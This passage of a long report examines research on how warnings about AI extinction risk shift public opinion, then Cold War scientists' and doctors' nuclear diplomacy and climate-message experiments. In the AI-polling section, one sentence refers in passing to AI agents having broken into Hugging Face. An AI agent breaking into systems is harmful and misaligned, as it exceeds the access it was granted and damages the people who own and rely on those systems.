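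In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Seven participants raised their estimate, 21 lowered it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

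One of the eleven texts was a decoy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI is dangerous. It did poorly at raising their estimates, but the text on expert opinion did worst of all, which casts some doubt on campaigns that rely on the signatures of famous scientists. A reader suggested that many participants may have found the experts reassuring. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A statement that lists names without a number might avoid this problem.

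The arguments that did best were about people losing control of events, for example because they have dangerous tools or because change comes too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species did less well. Only about 45 people read each argument, so small differences in ranking mean little.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, measured a larger change after showing 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about extinction risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose by almost seven points, and videos had more effect than articles. Georgiadis also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, judging by where they placed AI among possible causes of extinction. Counting only the rises overstates a message's effect, because some people change their answers for no particular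 reason.

Support for military involvement in AI did not rise among these participants, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that warnings encourage a race with China. But the finding may not hold for Republicans, because the participants came from an online panel whose American members lean liberal. According to one commenter, 74% of those members preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

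The survey at Harvard followed a longer and more balanced event. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. The audience's median estimate rose by 20 points, but this overstates the change because participants chose among seven ranges, and the median only had to move from one range to the next to rise that much. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

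| Test | People | Average estimate before | Change in points | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | 24% (all polls) | +1.3 | Readers of the music argument |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | 13.5% | +6.8 | None |
| Harvard event | 89 | 50.5% | +6.4 | None |

The Harvard audience was unusually worried about AI before the talk. Its median estimate was ten times the 5% median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Nearly everyone already called extinction risk a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Soares and Kestin wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* themselves, and they warn that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to give higher numbers. The 20% of self-described experts who lowered their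 estimates were two people out of ten.

Both the AI Impacts poll respondents and the Harvard audience were given counterarguments, but estimates fell in the poll and rose at Harvard. This may be because Soares could answer each objection, while the poll respondents read the objections last. The two audiences differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess. It would be easy to test by adding a reply to each counterargument in the poll, as a commenter on the AI Impacts results proposed.

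Some researchers ask people directly whether a message changed their view, though readers can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned, and 56% said it had made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

A September 2026 poll is some evidence that extinction warnings do affect people. Almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People do not always know their own reasons, and using a chatbot less puts no pressure on a government. But 37% also wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another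 18% wanted to stop it altogether. The Seismic test took place almost a year earlier, before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many researchers who study bias, deepfakes and other present harms also dislike extinction messages, but their concern is that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

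Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Readers in the second experiment rated the impact of these harms somewhat lower, but the larger third experiment did not replicate that result. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

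These are the best-designed tests of extinction messages. The messages changed beliefs a little and didn't seem to make people worry less about other harms, but they did not make extinction people's main concern. Governments and funders may also behave differently from newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether extinction stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention, all of which are limited.

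Campaigners who start by talking about jobs need to know whether headlines about everyday harms make people less worried about a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's study included a group that could help answer this, but they discuss only the effect of extinction headlines.

### From worry to petitions in three countries

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when politicians talk about AI and jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement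 combined the two.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |

The pessimistic statement, which is close to the jobs message that came first in the Seismic ranking, increased support for government action but did not make people more willing to sign anything. A jobs frame therefore does not automatically mobilise people. Perhaps people who worry about their jobs already knew what they wanted to sign, or perhaps a politician was the wrong messenger.

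Almost 43% of participants across all groups said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared. Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, but the effects of a single statement would probably have faded anyway.

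The results were similar in all three countries and did not differ significantly by political ideology. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were optimistic at the start, so it brought opinions closer together. None of the statements mentioned loss of control or extinction, so we can't infer from the experiment how Germans or Italians would respond to a warning about either.

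### Seven countries, and the people nobody has tested

In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, left-right ideology also did not predict whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, or which kind they preferred. Those who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety. The Annenberg survey did find a 22-point gap between American parties, but Americans were only a seventh of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, and people can agree that AI needs rules while disagreeing about whether the president has done enough.

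Nationality mattered more than ideology in people's views on who should regulate AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A message that asks for a treaty may therefore have less initial support in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

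Lundgren and Tallberg compared policies rather than warnings. People who see more risk want more safety, but this does not show that a warning would make a listener in Delhi see more risk. No published test of AI warnings appears to cover the public in China, India or Russia, or anywhere in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Participants in the tests described here lived in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. Warnings also appear to be untested on government officials, who would have to negotiate any joint rules. A campaigner in São Paulo who uses the Seismic ranking to put jobs before extinction is relying on the preferences of 1,063 Americans.

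## Nuclear weapons: Soviet and American scientists and doctors

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and their citizens rarely met. A few scientists and doctors still tried to convince people in both countries that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone. Their effort is the closest precedent for warning a rival about a shared danger, and historians have since looked for its effects in Soviet archives.

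### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

On 23 December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described the dangers of nuclear war in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril". He thought the next step should be an authoritative statement by scientists, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Albert Einstein signed such a statement days before his death, and Russell released it in London in July 1955. None of the eleven signatories lived in the Soviet Union, though Frédéric Joliot-Curie was a prominent French communist.

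In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signatories spoke "as human beings, members of the species Man", and promised not to use a single word that would appeal to one group rather than another. They warned that a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that radioactive dust from many such bombs might end the human race. They admitted that no expert was certain of this, but said that those who knew most were the gloomiest. They also noticed that "mankind" is an abstract word and that people hardly imagine the danger is to themselves and their children, a problem that AI campaigners would rediscover 70 years later.

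This message warned of extinction, and it also asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories didn't think a ban on nuclear weapons would be enough, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out.

The eleven signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had agreed to set aside their politics, but two of them still added reservations in footnotes. Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which left room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any arms reduction be balanced and cover all armaments, presumably because the Soviet Union had the larger army.

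### The Pugwash conferences

The manifesto called for scientists to meet, and in 1957 they did, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became the best-known unofficial dialogue of the Cold War and a model for later ones, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security with each other when the conferences began.

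Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, write that American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hawks said it served Western imperialism. Neither delegation was fully independent of its government. The Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. Some of the Americans kept in close touch with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one advisory board from pursuing bilateral talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

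This interference was also useful because it meant governments were listening. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who may have reported on the meetings directly to the leadership. The Americans' contacts with the White House helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were worth talking to. Delegates without such ties had less influence on the agenda. Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates assumed that each of their countries would keep enough to deter the other.

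### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

The best-studied idea to pass through Pugwash is that defending a country against nuclear missiles can make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack could destroy 800 of the victim's. The victim could still fire 200, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither country attacks. If one of them then builds a defence that can stop 200 missiles, it could strike first and hope to escape retaliation. Its rival can respond by building more missiles, which speeds up the arms race, or by planning to fire first in a crisis, before most of its missiles are destroyed.

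American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control within the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, calls them an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes and about what governments should do. They belonged to several factions but agreed on enough to act together against their opponents. The American government used their ideas as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union.

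The American argument against missile defence was unfamiliar in the Soviet Union. Soviet generals still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and missile defence seemed obviously good. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic to it, according to two American scientists who had met him before and after.

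Much of the persuasion happened outside the main Pugwash conferences, which were too large for detailed work. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, participants proposed a separate Soviet-American study group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 to 1975 (Kubbig, 1996, *Communicators in the Cold War*). At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

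In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on scientists and doctors who worked across the Iron Curtain, argues that the Soviet scientists' advice was an important reason why Moscow agreed. Rani went through this argument step by step:

| Claim | Evidence from Pugwash |
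|---|---|
| The meetings produced new policy ideas | None; the Americans brought the idea with them |
| They changed participants' minds | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak |
| Participants changed their government's policy | Weak |
| They built trust between the scientists | Strong |

The evidence of influence on Soviet leaders is weaker. Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had access to Leonid Brezhnev and his prime minister, but almost no record survives of what the scientists told them. Soviet officials started using the American argument in public and in private talks, though perhaps only because it was convenient in negotiations. They could also have heard it from American officials rather than from the scientists.

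Brezhnev may not have needed the argument. He wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and his technical advisers may already have concluded that missile defences didn't work, in which case he gave up nothing of value. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's explanation, that Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and the scientists tipped the balance. Kubbig is more confident that the scientists radically changed Moscow's position. One reader asked how Rani could give roughly even odds and still call Pugwash a big win for unofficial diplomacy. The best answer is probably that even a 50% chance of having helped bring about such a treaty is a lot for a series of conferences.

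The sources also warrant caution. One of the most valuable documents Evangelista found in Moscow is a 1972 report in which the head of the Soviet Pugwash group justified continued government support. Its writer had every reason to make the conferences sound influential.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s, influence also ran from Moscow to Washington. President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defence in March 1983, and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov responded by setting up a committee of scientists. The committee asked American scientists in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and the two groups began to visit each other.

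Von Hippel (2013), a Princeton physicist who took part in the exchanges, recalls that when the Americans chose Velikhov as their contact, they didn't know he belonged to Mikhail Gorbachev's circle of advisers. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising politician, on a trip to Britain in December 1984, and Gorbachev became the Soviet leader three months later.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused. American opponents of a test ban had long said that the Soviet Union would cheat, for example by setting off bombs in huge caverns that would muffle the shock 300-fold. von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, describe what the scientists did about it:

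1. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that private groups set up their own stations to detect nuclear explosions.
2. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed stations around the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov obtained his government's approval within days.
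3. On 9 July 1986 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began setting up three stations around the Soviet test site.
4. In August the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

The vote did not produce a law. It took six more years to find enough support in the Senate, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Still, few other warnings or proposals from this period affected a legislature so quickly and visibly. By putting Americans inside the Soviet Union, NRDC succeeded in showing that inspection there was no obstacle to a test ban.

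The demonstration also did not require a sceptical congressman to trust Velikhov's word, because Americans were reading the instruments. Jonathan Berger, a seismologist who helped to run the project, said in the Los Angeles Times' *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests* that he had "a strong suspicion" that Moscow had motives other than science, but he expected the measurements to be valuable anyway.

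The following year Velikhov took American visitors, including three members of the House, to an unfinished radar in Siberia that Washington considered a violation of the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing a missile defence, but in a place where the treaty did not allow one. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to demolish the radar. Von Hippel and colleagues conclude that visits and demonstrations attract far more attention than papers. They are describing their own work, but the dates of the House vote and the demolition support their conclusion.

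### Doctors and "the final epidemic"

Two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of Moscow, made the case to a much larger public. They had known each other since the 1960s, and their organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), dates from 1980. Five years later it had 145,000 members in 41 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nobel Peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* (1985).

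Chazov (1985), in *Acceptance Speech*, called nuclear war "the final epidemic" and said that the Hippocratic Oath did not allow doctors to keep silent about it. Doctors can't treat the victims of a disaster that kills doctors and destroys hospitals, so they have to prevent it. They also recommend ways to avoid an illness without first asking whose fault it is, so listeners could accept the warning without taking a side in the Cold War.

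The frame gave Soviet censors little to object to, and Chazov was a deputy health minister who had been personal physician to three Soviet leaders. In June 1982 Soviet national television broadcast an uncut, hour-long discussion of nuclear war by three American and three Soviet doctors. Hardly any Western critic of the arms race had spoken to so many Soviet citizens before. Nobody seems to have measured what viewers thought of it.

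IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1985. The Norwegian Nobel Committee stressed in its *Press release* (1985) that Soviet and American doctors had founded the group together. Moscow praised the award. The Los Angeles Times' *Nobel peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* pointed out that Soviet media had called the same prize a reward for "anti-Sovietism" when the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov won it ten years earlier.

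Journalists and politicians recalled that Chazov had been one of 25 Soviet academicians who signed a letter attacking Sakharov in 1973. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and nine other Christian Democratic party leaders asked the Nobel committee not to give him the prize (Los Angeles Times, *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest*, 1985). Some people in Bonn thought that Moscow was steering the whole organisation ("Moskau-gesteuert"; Humanistische Union, 2026). Reporters in Oslo were haranguing Chazov about the letter when a Soviet television journalist collapsed in front of them. Lown, Chazov and other doctors in the room gave him CPR, Time reported.

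Lown answered the criticism by saying that civil liberties mattered but the right to survive came before all other rights. This was a better defence of the organisation's choice of subject than of Chazov. A Soviet doctor who had stood up for Sakharov would not have appeared on television or treated three general secretaries. Many West Germans distrusted Chazov because of the same loyalty that gave him access to Soviet audiences. The Chinese members of the 2026 Sanders panel, who appeared with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, met similar suspicion because of where they worked.

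The more serious charge is that IPPNW's demands helped Moscow, whether or not Moscow directed the campaign. When IPPNW won the prize, Lown said that he "fully endorses" Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). A halt by both countries was an even-handed demand, but the Soviet Union had already stopped testing, so all the pressure fell on Washington. Any other group that wanted a test ban in 1985 would also have helped Moscow, even if it had no Soviet members.

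### Nuclear winter

Most warnings about nuclear war were about the enemy's bombs, but in the early 1980s scientists found that a country's own bombs could also endanger it. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen and his American colleague John Birks calculated in 1982 that smoke from burning forests and oil could block much of the sunlight after a nuclear war. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other Americans then added the smoke from burning cities. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the interior of the northern continents fell to between −15 and −25 °C for weeks. They called this effect nuclear winter and published their results in *Science* in December 1983.

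In the earlier example of two countries with 1,000 missiles each, the smoke would still destroy the attacker's own harvest, even if the attacker had a perfect defence or destroyed all of its victim's missiles on the ground. This message suited both sides because Soviet and American generals could accept it without trusting the other country or believing it was peaceful.

Soviet scientists could also present nuclear winter as their own finding. In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences simulated the same kind of nuclear war with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and also found severe cooling. When Sagan and his colleagues announced their results in Washington that autumn, scientists in Moscow joined the discussion by satellite. But Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an American model and used the Americans' estimates of smoke, so their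 result was less independent than it appeared.

Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The first American model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans to keep the land warm or winds to move the smoke. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model and found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. Sagan had made himself easy to criticize by describing the danger in a popular Sunday magazine almost two months before the paper appeared. Since 2007 several groups with modern climate models have again found severe and long-lasting cooling. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much soot burning cities would send high into the atmosphere, which no one can test safely.

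Some people also claimed that nuclear winter was Soviet propaganda. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said the KGB had invented the story and planted it in the West. No document has confirmed this, and the known sequence of events counts against it, because Crutzen, Birks and Sagan's group published their calculations and methods, which other Western scientists could check. Soviet officials did use the result afterwards.

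Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowledge of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, and Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview. But people who accepted the science still disagreed about policy. Sagan thought nuclear winter called for deep cuts in weapons, while the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's missile defence. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, separates factual learning, about what the weapons do, from inferential learning, about what to do in response. Sagan and the Pentagon largely agreed on the facts but disagreed on the response. Similarly, the senator who hears that AI is dangerous and wants to build it faster may accept the same facts as those who warn about AI but draw a different conclusion.

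### "The Day After" and Reagan's sentence

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The Seismic Foundation's researchers cite it as a film that moved opinion, but surveys from the time are less clear. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on arms policy. Two psychologists, Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, reported somewhat larger changes in how viewers felt and what they said they would do.

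Several things may explain the film's small effect on policy views. Most viewers already thought a nuclear war would be terrible. The film doesn't show who started the war or what could have prevented it. Right after it ended, the secretary of state, George Shultz, said on the same channel that preventing such a war was already the government's policy. Many people had also made up their minds before the film aired, after two years of mass protest for a freeze on nuclear weapons, including a march of about a million people in New York in June 1982.

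The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it in October, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country must have a deterrent and make sure that there was never a nuclear war, so the film seems to have confirmed both parts of his existing policy. Soviet television showed it in 1987, when Gorbachev was already negotiating large arms cuts. It could hardly have changed Soviet policy, but it let Soviet viewers see ordinary Americans as victims.

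At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This is close to what Russell and Einstein had asked governments to acknowledge 30 years before. Leaders on both sides had already expressed this belief. Brezhnev said in 1981 that it was dangerous madness to expect to win a nuclear war, and Reagan used the same words as the declaration in a radio address in April 1982. Both statements came before the film, nuclear winter and the doctors' Nobel Prize of October 1985, so the belief did not originate with any of them.

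The two leaders had not said it together before. Reagan's officials had come into office convinced that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and Soviet leaders feared the same of them. The joint statement gave each government something to quote when the other's generals talked about winning, but it set no limits on weapons and provided for no inspections. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of missiles followed in 1987, after Gorbachev dropped his demand that Reagan first restrict missile defence.

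Public protest probably affected the timing of the talks more than their content. Knopf, who studied American protest movements from the 1950s to the 1980s, found that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan into negotiating earlier than he had planned. The campaigners never got a freeze. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details, though they could help again when the Senate had to approve a treaty.

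### A treaty without the nuclear powers

IPPNW later launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, whose members worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons, whereas Pugwash had tried to persuade advisers in the two most heavily armed countries. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, doctors and relief workers explained to diplomats what a single nuclear explosion would do to a city and how little help anyone could give. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. The campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

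None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. According to Knopf, the treaty's supporters expected this and hoped that the treaty would slowly make the weapons less acceptable everywhere. He suggests that the conferences may have done more than the treaty to reduce the danger, at least in the short run. His reason is that they made officials learn about the effects of nuclear war, but most of those officials could not have started one.

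The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited Soviet and American missile defences but left both countries' missiles in place. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans all nuclear weapons, but the countries that joined it had already given theirs up or never had any. A campaign that counts signatures would prefer the 2017 treaty. Judging whether a treaty made war less likely would also require asking what its signatories were able to do.

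### Ideas, money and leaders

In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) finds a strong case that the scientists and doctors made a difference. Many people think that none of these groups made much difference, usually because they believe Reagan's military build-up forced a bankrupt Soviet Union to give in. Abrams calls this a conservative myth. He was a founding vice president of IPPNW, so he was partly judging his own work.

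Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to end the arms race. Snyder (1988) argued, while Gorbachev was still in power, that he wanted to join the world economy and cut military spending, and that he and his allies promoted ideas about security that suited these goals. The army had also lost much of its power to stop him. On this account, the scientists supplied arguments for a policy he would have wanted anyway.

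Cost and persuasion are hard to separate here, because the scientists' advice was often about cost. Studies led by the physicist Roald Sagdeev recommended that the Soviet Union not copy Reagan's missile defence but develop much cheaper ways to get past it. Even a leader who is short of money will keep spending if he believes he must match every American weapon, so someone has to convince him that he can safely stop. Gorbachev wanted a way out of the arms race because he needed to save money, but that doesn't explain why he chose to halt tests and let American scientists into Kazakhstan.

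*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that as the Soviet system opened up after 1989, the same scientists became freer to campaign for the same policies but got fewer of them adopted. Under the old system, it was difficult to reach the leader, but anyone who convinced him could rely on the state to carry out the decision. Spreading power more widely let more people be heard but made it harder for them to get a policy carried out. The message and the messengers had hardly changed, so much of the scientists' earlier success must have come from Velikhov's access to a leader who was willing to listen.

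Even the successes had limited effects. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing for more than a decade after the ABM Treaty. Deep cuts came only after Gorbachev took power, along with an agreement to turn uranium from about 20,000 Soviet warheads into fuel for American power stations. An American physicist had proposed the idea to a Soviet official at a workshop in 1991.

Most of the agreements have now ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the treaty on medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Pugwash (2026) warns that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal and some are enlarging theirs. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain repeated the sentence from Geneva word for word. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later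 and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons against anyone who interfered.

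## Climate change: reframing for conservatives and tests in many countries

Nuclear scientists advising Moscow could change policy by convincing one leader, but climate scientists have had to persuade voters, because cutting greenhouse gases affects how nearly everyone travels, heats their home and earns a living. In the United States, they have persuaded far more Democrats than Republicans. In April 2021, 49% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that addressing climate change was a top concern, according to The Journalist's Resource. Psychologists and political scientists have been trying to close that gap for more than a decade, so there are many more experiments on climate messages than on AI messages.

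### How climate became a party issue

American leaders were not divided over climate change at first. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". But Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Many scholars blame conservative think tanks and fossil-fuel interests, which spread doubt about the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic leaders also caused some of the doubt by speaking up for the science.

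Suppose a Republican farmer who has never thought much about global warming sees Al Gore on the evening news calling for action on it. He already distrusts Gore on taxes and guns, so he concludes that global warming is another of Gore's causes. He starts to doubt the science without any Republican telling him to.

To see whether this happened across the country, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism going back to 1986. They used software to track what party leaders said about climate in the news. Scepticism rose and fell with these party cues, especially those from Democrats. But a new treaty or bill could have produced the same pattern by prompting both Democratic speeches and an industry campaign, so they also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, which supported their explanation.

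Many conservatives also reject evolution, but politicians seldom argue about it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the best predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. General distrust of scientists can't easily explain this difference, because it should affect views on both subjects.

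The name of a policy can be a party cue. In *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, McConnell asked 1,203 residents of the rural western United States about a package of climate and social policies. Calling the package "the Green New Deal", a name strongly associated with Democrats, lowered support by 9.1 percentage points.

### Conservatives in other countries

If conservatism itself made people doubt climate science, we would expect conservatives everywhere to be more doubtful. A survey in spring 2016 compared the United States with 24 other countries and territories. Among other things, it measured the correlation between right-wing views and doubt that humans cause climate change. A correlation of 0 means that people's politics don't help predict their doubts, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

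| Place | Correlation |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 |
| Australia | 0.30 |
| Japan | 0.20 |
| Canada | 0.16 |
| Britain | 0.08 |
| Germany | −0.04 |
| India | −0.20 |
| Average of all 24 outside the United States | 0.08 |

In the United States, about 19% of the variation in doubt about climate science goes along with politics, as measured by the squared correlation. In the average country elsewhere, the share is less than 1%. In India, people on the right doubted the science less than people on the left.

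The survey also measured political views in four other ways, including belief in conspiracy theories and attitudes to hierarchy. The United States was the only country where all five measures were clearly linked to doubt about climate change. About three-quarters of the links tested were too weak to rule out chance. But with about 160 usable answers per country, the margin of error was roughly 0.15, so the survey could have missed a weak link in a country like Britain.

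The link between conservatism and doubt about climate change tended to be stronger in countries that emit more carbon per person. One possible reason is that industries there have more to lose, and so more reason to fund campaigns that spread doubt. Another is that people there expect to give up more. Either way, American campaigners who blame "conservatives" for climate doubt are describing a pattern that mostly reflects American politics.

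### Arguing from conservative values

If party leaders created the division, a campaigner might bypass them by appealing directly to voters' values. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds rather than the speaker's own. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) drew on a theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds. American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

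Feinberg and Willer first asked 187 people to judge a man after reading about his day. In one version he recycled a plastic water bottle, and in another he threw it away. The more liberal readers rated his morality at 3.6 on a six-point scale when he threw the bottle away and 4.5 when he recycled it. The more conservative readers' ratings did not clearly differ between these two versions.

The researchers then looked at the moral arguments environmentalists were making to the public in 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles. Arguments about harm and care were the most common, and arguments about purity were the least common. Environmentalists were therefore, perhaps unintentionally, mostly giving conservatives an argument suited to liberals.

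In the main experiment, 308 people each read one of three texts. The first was about the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a dead coral reef and cracked earth. The second described nature as dirty and contaminated, with pictures of smog over a city, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking foul water. The third was a history of neckties.

Conservatives who read the purity text had more favorable attitudes to the environment than those who read either of the other texts, and the difference between liberals and conservatives nearly disappeared. They were also more likely to believe in global warming, which narrowed the gap with liberals but didn't close it. The text seems to have had these effects partly because it disgusted them. Liberals gave similar answers whichever text they read.

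This experiment became a standard example of moral reframing, but it included few committed conservatives. Participants placed themselves at 3.06 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The results for "more conservative" readers are estimates for someone at about 4.4, just right of the midpoint. Support for environmental laws was higher after the purity text than after the text about neckties, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07).

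### Promising other benefits

Another way to reach sceptics is to promise them something they want anyway, such as jobs or cleaner air. For *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2015), Bain, Milfont and colleagues questioned 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants who believed in climate change imagined their country after it had limited the problem, while those who didn't imagined their country after people had taken steps to limit it. Everyone then said whether various aspects of society would be better or worse.

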